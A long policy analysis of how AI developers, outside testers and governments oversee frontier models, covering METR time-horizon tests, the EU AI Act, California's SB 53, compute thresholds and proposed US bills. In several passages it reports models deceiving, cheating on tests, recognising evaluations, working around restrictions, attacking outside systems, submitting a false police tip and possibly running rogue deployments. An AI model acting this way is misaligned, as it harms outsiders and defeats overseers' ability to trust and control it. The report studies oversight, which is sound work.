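A company can try to show that a model cannot do something dangerous by giving it hard tasks that it fails. Even a careful test eventually becomes too easy, and it is called saturated once the model passes most of the tasks. The company can then no longer use the test as evidence that the model is safe. Passing does not show that the model is dangerous either, because the real activity may be harder than anything in the test.

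METR's main measure illustrates the problem. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. METR pays experts to do the tasks, records how long they take, and fits a curve that works roughly like this:

Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ time horizon)^slope)

The slope describes how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When a task is as long as the time horizon, the formula gives a 50 per cent chance of success whatever the slope.

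Suppose a model completes 75 per cent of eight-hour tasks, and the test contains nothing longer. Its time horizon must be above eight hours, but how far above depends on the slope. The time horizon is about 14 hours if the slope is 2, 24 hours if it is 1, and 72 hours if it is 0.5. Results on shorter tasks help to estimate the slope, but a few unusual or faulty tasks can change the estimate considerably.

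In early 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The test had few very long tasks, and METR had often guessed how long a person would need for them. If Anthropic had needed to show that the model's time horizon was below 40 hours, this test could not have done so, even though the best estimate was about 12. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best models would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought that forecast too conservative.

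Small decisions by the analysts also matter more as a test saturates. In March 2026, METR (2026) described a mistake in its statistical model. Correcting it lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent but had less effect on earlier ones. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The obvious solution is to write harder tasks, but these take longer to check against human performance. Two experts each attempting 50 new 32-hour tasks would need a combined 3,200 hours, or 80 working weeks. The best models may have improved considerably by the time the results are ready. METR also lacks the staff to test every model. When it updated its list in May, it had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3.

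METR added longer tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Models were still improving exponentially on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Many abilities that matter for safety, such as choosing a good research direction, can't be checked that way, so the report also included tasks that needed human judges. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

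Those two tasks are not saturated, so they can still reveal limits. But they are slower to score, and the results depend partly on who judges them. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who often criticises inflated claims about AI, welcomed the more open-ended tests but said much more work was needed.

### What outside testers can see

Outside testers can correct some of the bias in a company's own tests if they get access to the model and enough information about it. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025, it used another AI system to read the model's written reasoning. This helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not doing badly on the tests on purpose, and it uncovered many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about the model, and METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* says the answers made METR more confident that its results were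 not misleading. METR still had to rely partly on the company's answers, much as the FAA relied on Boeing's documents in delegated review.

METR later gained wider access for its first Frontier Risk Report, examining the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report March–June 2026* describes this access as unprecedented. The Frontier Risk Report concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without people's knowledge. The review included some models that customers could not use, so it covered risks that a check just before release would miss.

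Outside assessors cannot always publish the evidence they see. In November 2026 METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and concluded that it might have doubled the pace. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern. But readers have to trust METR's judgement, and METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

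METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its findings depended on them. It could also freely share its main conclusions about risk. This arrangement is much better than a summary that doesn't tell readers that anything is missing, although other researchers still can't check the reasoning.

### OpenAI slows down

In July 2026, AI agents in one of OpenAI's own cybersecurity evaluations broke into Hugging Face, an outside platform for sharing AI models. The company also had early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that in August the company paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes plans to make its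 research systems more secure, monitor models' reasoning more closely and do more research on alignment, or getting models to behave as people intend.

OpenAI's response fitted the framework, which requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical threshold. The company acted on preliminary evidence, without waiting for proof that Astra had crossed that threshold, while Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors kept waiting for another examination. But OpenAI's decision to slow down was partly a reaction to harm, since its agents had already attacked another organisation.

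The incident also showed that a decision about release can come too late, because the model involved had affected people outside OpenAI before any of them could use it. On 28 September OpenAI proposed moving one of the main checks earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing a major training run that uses reward signals. Ideally these would be "safety cases", the detailed, evidence-backed arguments that aviation and the nuclear industry already use to show that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI called this standard an aspiration and admitted that it would be hard to make such arguments as rigorous for AI.

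On the same day, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that it had failed alignment tests, including tests of honesty. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions when pursuing a task.

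This suggests that OpenAI kept at least part of the promise it made after the GPT-4o update. In early 2025 a poor score for deception would not normally have stopped a launch, but in 2026 it did. The decision also had downsides for OpenAI. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) points out that it came a day before the company's developer conference, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models.

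The cancellation is documented, but the test results and the reasons for it come from OpenAI. Some independent evidence makes them more believable. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had just reported that GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale, carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The model often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the results harder to interpret, but it also attacked targets that its own output had described as real.

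If the earlier release, GPT-6 Astra, already had some of the faults the institute found, OpenAI may have set its release standards too low for that model or used tests that missed the faults. OpenAI may have released that version and shelved the next because its standards had risen or because the newer model was much worse.

OpenAI said it would use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the faults, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. If a developer keeps adjusting a model until it passes the tests it failed, the scores may improve more than the model's behaviour does. New tests that nobody used during the repair would give better evidence that the faults were fixed.

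OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, said that the company's stricter requirements were slowing releases. The company now describes separate checks for research, use by its own staff and public release. Jackson praised the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra but argued that no private company should make such decisions alone, because the financial pressure to release is strong and competitors may be less careful. This objection still holds despite OpenAI's restraint, because the company could change its policy next year.

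### Anthropic takes its tests off the internet

Anthropic also found that its tests could affect outsiders. In October 2026 it reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, which the site marked as spam. Anthropic said the overall impact was minimal, but Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

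Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders immediately, but it may make the tests less informative. Many customers let Claude use the web, and a model may behave differently on an imitation website, especially if it recognises the imitation. The company could reduce this problem by building more realistic copies of websites, or by restoring access gradually under close supervision. Both would take more staff time, making it harder to test thoroughly in a short period.

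### The promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause training if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. From October 2024 the policy also said Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed the same danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic removed the commitment to pause.

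Anthropic's main reason for changing its policy was competition. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the developer that stopped would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic added that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that one company might be unable to meet the strictest security requirements alone. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits the company to publishing safety goals and regular reports on risk.

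Critics replied that a company can't credibly warn about a danger while racing towards it. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement objected that Anthropic warned against AI that improves itself while trying to build it first. Its organisers also cited the abandoned promise, and counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

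The two sides disagree mainly about what would happen if Anthropic stopped. A pause would achieve little if rivals took its customers and continued at the same speed, but it could achieve a lot if it put pressure on rivals or persuaded governments to act. OpenAI's slowdown is some evidence that a leading developer can hold back without waiting for the others, at least for a few months. But it does not show that rivals would follow, and a developer would lose far more in a long pause.

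The old promise resembled the limits that automatically pause trading on a stock exchange, because Anthropic had fixed its response in advance. Such a rule is most useful when the pressure to continue is strong, so the 2024 exception for competition had already weakened it. The promise was also harder to apply than a trading limit. An exchange can measure a fall in prices precisely, but Anthropic had to judge whether its own safeguards were adequate, using tests that were becoming less informative. This made the promise weaker than it looked, but it does not explain why Anthropic had to drop it instead of defining it better.

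Removing the promise to pause also made Anthropic harder to hold to account. Outsiders could have accused it of breaking that promise, whereas now they can only criticise its risk reports, and the company can publish a worrying report and still carry on. OpenAI had given itself similar flexibility in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, which allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

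### Whether bad news can travel

All these processes depend on staff telling decision-makers and outside testers what they have found. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

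The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, all three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI has good reason to control sensitive information, especially about models that may be able to carry out serious cyberattacks, and safety staff can break a reasonable rule. But outside testers often learn what to look for from the employees who know a model best. If those employees worry about how the company will later judge their conversations, they may not mention their most important doubts.

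Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, other staff may also become more cautious, because they can see that three colleagues lost their jobs but not exactly what those colleagues did. Boeing's delegates were in a similar position, and many worried about what would happen if they reported pressure.

A company could reduce this fear by agreeing with its outside testers on written rules for what staff may share. It could list the information that staff must protect and promise not to punish anyone for sharing anything else. The rules would also make a later dismissal easier to judge, because an independent person could compare what the employee said with what the rules allowed.

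## Public oversight of advanced AI

Governments have begun to oversee some of the decisions that AI companies used to make alone. The European Union and California have laws in force, government institutes test models, and members of the US Congress have proposed several bills. These bodies need time to hire staff, write standards or examine models, and AI models improve in the meantime.

### How far models may advance during a review

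A rough way to measure the gap is to ask how much models' time horizons would grow during a review. Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that pace held, the growth over any delay would be:

Growth = 2^(months of delay ÷ 3.6)

The FDA's deadline for reviewing an ordinary drug is ten months. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a model's time horizon would grow about sevenfold in that time. Most measures in the draft SAFE AI Act, a US bill, would take 18 months to start, enough time for five doublings, or 32-fold growth. The best public models can now complete some tasks of up to 27 hours, and 32 times that is 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work.

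The result depends heavily on the doubling time, which Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) found to be about seven months when they introduced the measure.

| Delay | Growth if doubling takes 3.6 months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 6.9-fold | 2.7-fold |
| 18 months | 32-fold | 5.9-fold |

The trend in METR's time horizons seems more reliable than the time horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the estimates of how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by at most 10 per cent, but a consistent error in those estimates could make the time horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Over 18 months, even a 10 per cent error in the doubling time would put growth in the time horizons anywhere between 23-fold and 47-fold.

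Tenfold increases in the length of tasks AI can complete may not all represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for models than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

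Models also do less well on ordinary work than on METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's data with OpenAI's and Google's figures for how AI performs inside those companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived the extrapolated horizons from a general index of AI ability, and critics replied that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers.

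The danger a model poses depends on what it can do, who can use it and what safeguards it has, not on the length of the tasks it can complete. One model could give a would-be attacker dangerous advice in a short answer, while another could spend weeks on harmless bookkeeping. A 32-fold increase in task length means that a regulator's test results could be badly out of date after 18 months, but models would not necessarily be 32 times as dangerous.

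### The EU AI Act

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by their intended use. It banned a few uses, such as some kinds of social scoring, and set stricter requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as choosing between job applicants. General-purpose models did not fit this scheme well, because the developer doesn't decide whether a model is used to write a poem or rank CVs.

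EU governments had started discussing general-purpose AI before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but they and the European Parliament settled most of the rules for general-purpose AI afterwards. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued that developers should regulate themselves through codes of conduct. Negotiators agreed on binding rules the next month, and the EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024.

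Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to document them and follow a copyright policy. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Developers do not need permission before release, but they must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the main threshold or of learning that it will.

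A code of practice explains how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. Independent experts drafted it for the European Commission, which published it in July 2025, ten weeks after the legal deadline. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

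The Act let the Commission start enforcing these rules only on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand documents, examine a model, and order its developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the EU market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

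The rules for high-risk uses have taken longer. They were due to apply in August 2026, or a year later for AI in products such as machinery and medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. The new dates are December 2027 and August 2028.

| Delay | Length | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| From the proposal to agreement on general-purpose models | 32 months | New technology, then political disagreement |
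| Code of practice, after its deadline | 10 weeks | Slow drafting and negotiation |
| From general-purpose duties to enforcement | 12 months | Lawmakers' choice |
| Postponement for high-risk uses | 16 months | Missing standards and political pressure |
| Postponement for AI in regulated products | 12 months | Missing standards and political pressure |

Only the first of these delays was largely due to a change in technology. The postponed rules cover uses such as recruitment, which were already in the 2021 proposal, while the dates for the newer rules on general-purpose models mostly stayed the same.

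In May 2023 the European Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write technical standards for the AI Act by April 2025, and they missed that date. Without the standards, a company selling recruitment software would have had to obey the law without knowing what evidence would satisfy an inspector. The standards were late partly because researchers still disagree about how to measure qualities such as fairness and robustness. The standards bodies also started before the law's text was final, and their committees work by consensus.

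Politics affected the response to the missing standards. In July 2025 executives from more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause that would also have covered general-purpose models. The Commission could have published temporary specifications instead of postponing the rules, but it would have needed staff to write them.

### Computing power as a stand-in for risk

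The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to "frontier models" trained with more than 10^26 operations. Both laws set proxy thresholds, which here use training computation as a stand-in for risk to determine which models are covered.

Computing power is a convenient regulatory threshold because developers can estimate it before training begins and small firms can rarely afford enough to reach the threshold. Like the FCC's line between basic and enhanced services, it lets officials sort products without studying each one. But it measures the resources used to train a model rather than the capabilities the law is meant to address.

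On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). These included some models that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, reports that McCandlish also clarified that the figure includes computing used after initial training. A commenter there pointed out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more.

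SB 53 requires developers to publish a report on a frontier model's abilities and intended uses before releasing it. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. Neither requirement applies to a Claude model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, however capable it is. Anthropic would still have to follow SB 53 for any model above that threshold. McCandlish did not say in the statement how many of the models also fell below the EU's lower threshold.

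Computing thresholds can become outdated in two ways: more models can reach them, and models with the same abilities can come to fall below them. When negotiators chose 10^25 operations for the EU rule in 2023, very few models had reached that level. More than 30 had by mid-2025, so the rule came to cover more developers than the negotiators may have expected. Better training methods also let developers get the same ability from less computing. If the computing needed for a given ability fell to a third each year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 3.3 × 10^25 in a year and would drop below 10^25 after about 25 months.

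### How the two laws count and how they can change

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
| What counts | Computing used to improve the model before release, including initial training, fine-tuning and making synthetic training data | The original training run, plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other major changes |
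| Models below the threshold | The Commission can add a model because of its abilities or reach | No equivalent power |
| Models above the threshold | A developer can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk | The model is covered, but the heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Changing the threshold | The Commission can amend it unless the Parliament or member states object, usually within three months | A state department must recommend changes each year from January 2027, but only the legislature can make them |

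The difference over synthetic data could affect whether a model exceeds California's threshold. A developer might use 4 × 10^25 operations for initial training and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its answers. It might use another 5 × 10^25 to generate practice material with a larger model. The total under the EU's method would be 1.2 × 10^26. SB 53 doesn't expressly mention synthetic data, so the developer could argue that its total is only 7 × 10^25, which is below California's threshold.

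The EU's rules are easier to correct. The Commission can apply them to a dangerous model below the threshold without changing the threshold for everyone else, and an independent scientific panel can alert it to such models. The Commission still needs staff to notice the model and build a case. California's law includes a duty to review it at set times. But if the first review recommends a change in January 2027 and legislators pass it that autumn, the change would normally take effect in January 2028. Three or four more generations of models could come out by then.

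Neither law counts the computing that a model uses when it answers a question or carries out a task. This gap has become more important. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in an international AI safety review produced with help from more than 100 experts, found that recent gains came increasingly from techniques applied after initial training, including letting models use more computing to work through a problem. *More compute, more capability*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that raising the limit on such computing changed how capable AI agents appeared and how fast the frontier seemed to move. A model may therefore be more dangerous in the hands of someone who can afford to run it for longer, even though its training total is the same.

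Other proxies also have gaps. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published OpenAI's figures for "pretraining loss", which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. He proposed that developers set common limits based on this measure and not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded by publishing Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Pretraining loss reflects improvements in training methods, which a count of operations misses, but Kaplan objects that it ignores reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, recommends monitoring several measures and reviewing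 the rules every three or six months. This would suit the pace of the technology, but Xavier does not test the proposal, and few legislatures could review rules that often.

Thresholds based on release also miss models that a company uses only internally. Anthropic published charts that include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心. The November model scored well above the company's best public one. SB 53 partly addresses this problem by requiring large developers to regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using frontier models internally. However, developers write these summaries themselves, and the requirement applies only to models above the law's threshold.

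### What the government institutes can see

Britain's AI Security Institute has the strongest record of published testing. By late 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. It has had no legal power to demand a model or block a release, so it has relied on developers to cooperate. Its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 found that models completed about half of apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks, up from 9 per cent in late 2023. Its testers also found ways around the safeguards of every system they examined, though this had become much harder for some systems.

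The American institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, for which Congress provided up to $10 million in 2024. That year OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test models before and after release. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker control computers the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The flaws could be fixed this quickly because the testers had access to the product and the company wanted to fix them.

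CAISI can test downloadable models without anyone's permission. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models it tested. The Commerce Department presented this as evidence of American superiority, which is a reason for another country's institute to repeat the tests.

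The EU AI Office, part of the Commission, has the strongest formal powers of the three and can require access to a model, including through its source code. It had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many worked on subjects other than safety, such as research and promoting AI. The office has also had to oversee the code of practice and write guidance for companies, so its head count is a poor guide to how many models it can examine at once.

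Testers with more access can still get inaccurate results. Bengio and colleagues found that reliable testing before release had become harder because models more often recognised tests and exploited loopholes in them. An institute may also set its computing limits too low. AISI reported in March 2026 that tests with modest limits understated models' abilities in cybersecurity tasks. An institute could therefore wrongly approve a model even if its testers made no mistakes, because the limits stopped the model from trying for long enough.

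The institutes have still found problems that matter for policy. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) mentions a report by Britain's AISI in which an Anthropic model adopted several fake identities. But the institute could not order Anthropic to act on the report, and Congress could not respond quickly because the Senate was in recess until mid-September.

### Three bills in the US Congress

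Congress already had AI bills to vote on, so most of its delay in regulating advanced AI was political. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Later that month, Republican senators blocked attempts to speed up two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Leading AI executives instead signed a voluntary safety accord with President Donald Trump, who had called warnings about AI safety a "hoax" earlier in the month.

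The White House has also acted without a new law, creating a Super Intelligence Force in October under the director of national intelligence (Hashim and Irwin 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). The force has told developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026) describes the administration's current approach as, in effect, approval before release. Although a president can start such a system quickly, a successor could end it just as fast.

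By early December, three bills proposed to give this kind of oversight a firmer legal basis. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer | Senator Adam Schiff | Representative Lori Trahan |
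| Who evaluates models | Government staff placed inside companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Approval before release | Models must meet government standards | Required for advanced models | No binding federal safety standards |
| Power to block | Yes, plus emergency orders | Yes | Yes |

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. Government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, so testing would cover unreleased models, which a release rule misses. Developers would be liable if their models took unintended actions that harmed other people. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities and require the company to keep people in control of AI research. Hashim and colleagues judge that this authority would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

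Unlike Boeing's delegates, government evaluators would not be paid by the company whose work they review. However, the government would have to find enough people who can test advanced models, and AI companies pay such people very well. Independent organisations might be easier to expand, but the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would then rely on delegated review. If developers choose and pay their own evaluators, a lenient organisation could attract more business.

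The SAFE AI draft's main weakness is its 18-month wait. The regulator would spend some of that time hiring evaluators and writing standards, and might make poor decisions if it started without either. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs says the bill "is built to adapt as the technology changes" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

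Other drafts would make blocking harder or limit the states. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a plan by Senate negotiators that included a power to block models but would have overridden state AI laws. If Congress passed such a plan and the federal agency then acted slowly, states could not act in its place. *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* (Tom's Hardware) reports that a draft Anthropic circulated would apply only where at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft could make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is under existing law.

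A high standard of proof for stopping a release would protect developers from having a useful model blocked over a speculative danger. But officials would have to predict a disaster before release, using tests that have become less reliable. If they also had to prove that the harm was likely, they might wait for more evidence, as Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors did.

### Acting early or waiting

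Bengio and colleagues call the choice between acting early and waiting the "evidence dilemma". Governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence. This dilemma resembles the one Collingridge described in 1980, except that AI models may change substantially before a law takes effect.

Supporters of early action worry most about false approvals. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) argues that Congress left social media companies to regulate themselves and has still not repaired the damage. Schiff sees developers losing control of AI agents as an early warning of something worse. A regulator can later approve a model it wrongly held back, but it can't undo deaths or recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Early action also gives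 regulators time to hire and train staff before their hardest decisions.

Those who would wait give more weight to false refusals and bad rules. A blocked model might have found new medicines or repaired insecure software. Expensive reviews may also favour the largest companies, which can afford them. The computing thresholds support part of this argument. California's had been in force for less than a year when McCandlish's statement showed how much it could miss. Naam's comparison suggests that lawmakers may also be reacting to forecasts that exaggerate what models can do in practice.

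The two sides could agree on how accurate a test is and still disagree about whether to use it. Suppose a regulator reviews 100 models with a test that catches 80 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of safe ones. If five of the models are dangerous, the test will flag four of those and about ten safe ones. Blocking the flagged models is worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. If only one in 100 is dangerous, the harm has to be more than 12 times as great. People who fear a catastrophe would use the test in either case, and people who expect mostly small, correctable harms would reject it in both.

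There is little evidence yet on how often a public AI regulator would make either mistake, so the case for acting early is stronger for some measures than for others. A duty to report serious incidents places a relatively small burden on developers and gives a government that waits evidence to learn from. Requiring approval for every advanced model is a larger burden and depends on tests that the regulator may not yet be able to run well. Emergency powers avoid most of that routine burden, but under the SAFE AI draft the Commerce Secretary would have them long before most of the bill's other measures began. In the meantime, any decision to halt a model would probably depend on the developer's own tests or on what the existing institutes had found.

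## Which institutional designs held up across the cases

The approvals, outside evaluators and emergency stops in the US AI bills all have precedents in other fields. The table compares eight designs. "Strong" evidence comes from a large sample with a good comparison group, and "weak" evidence comes from a few cases. The errors in the table are mostly false approvals, because few studies counted false refusals.

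| Design | Cases | Errors and delay | Conditions it needed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added capacity | Patent examiners' hours; FDA staff after 1992 | Fewer doubtful patents; shorter drug reviews | Trained staff who stay, and hours that managers do not take back | Strong for patents, moderate for drugs |
| Deadlines | FDA reviews since 1992 | Faster decisions, but more safety problems in drugs approved just before a deadline | Enough staff to finish, and freedom to miss the date | Strong on timing, moderate on errors |
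| Triage | Software flaws; the FCC's "enhanced" services; computing thresholds for AI | Less work on routine items, but some dangerous ones land in the wrong group | A sorting rule that tracks harm, and a way to find its mistakes | Weak to moderate |
| Staged approval | Accelerated drug approval; COVID-19 vaccines; M-Pesa; the UK sandbox | Earlier access, but some ineffective drugs stayed on sale for years | Prompt follow-up and the power to withdraw | Moderate for drugs, weak for sandboxes |
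| Automatic stops | Share-trading halts; Anthropic's promise to pause | Orderly reopenings in 2020 but confusion in 2015; Anthropic dropped its promise | A measurable limit, a cheap pause and an outside enforcer | Moderate for trading, weak elsewhere |
| Delegated review | Boeing 737 MAX; outside reviewers of medical devices | Much less work for the FAA, which missed a fatal design fault | Experts inside the regulator, and delegates who can safely report problems | Moderate |
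| Independent investigation | Air accidents; the 2010 flash crash; Silicon Valley Bank | Fewer repeats, but usually too late for the first failure | Full records, and distance from whoever gave approval | Moderate in aviation, weak elsewhere |
| Planned revision | US air-quality standards; California's SB 53 | Air standards changed as evidence improved, often late | A duty imposed from outside, and money for research | Weak to moderate |

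Giving reviewers more time has the best evidence behind it, because the patent studies compared the same examiners with more and fewer hours. But an agency can lose capacity much faster than it can rebuild it, as the FDA has found since 2025.

Several designs only postpone work. Staged approval, for example, shortens the first review but creates follow-up work, which often falls behind. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The FDA requires follow-up studies for drugs and devices*, found hundreds of required studies running late.

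Delegated review saves the most work when the regulator gives up the most control. GAO's *Medical Devices*, published in September 2026, describes a much more cautious form of delegation than the FAA's. Makers of some lower-risk devices can hire an FDA-accredited organisation to do the first review, but the FDA still makes the final decision, which limits the damage a lenient reviewer can do. These organisations handled only about 2 per cent of such applications between 2018 and 2025, and even at that scale, the FDA had set no deadline for completing its audits of the organisations.

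### Triage at the National Vulnerability Database

The US National Vulnerability Database lists known security flaws in software and hardware. Its analysts, who work for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), add details to each record, such as the severity of the flaw and the product versions it affects. This work, called enrichment, helps companies decide what to repair first. Like regulators, the analysts have more files than they have time to review, although the database doesn't approve products.

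The backlog began when the contract for the database's analysts ran out in February 2024 without a replacement. NIST knew by July 2022 that the analysts' employer could not bid for the next contract, according to the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which had paid about half the database's costs, had also stopped contributing. NIST signed a new contract in May 2024 but did not have a fully trained team until November.

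NIST promised to clear the backlog by the end of September 2024. The inspector general calculated that this would have required processing about 6,200 records a month, while a full team could have processed about 5,300. Instead, the backlog grew from about 13,000 records in June 2024 to more than 27,000 at the end of 2025.

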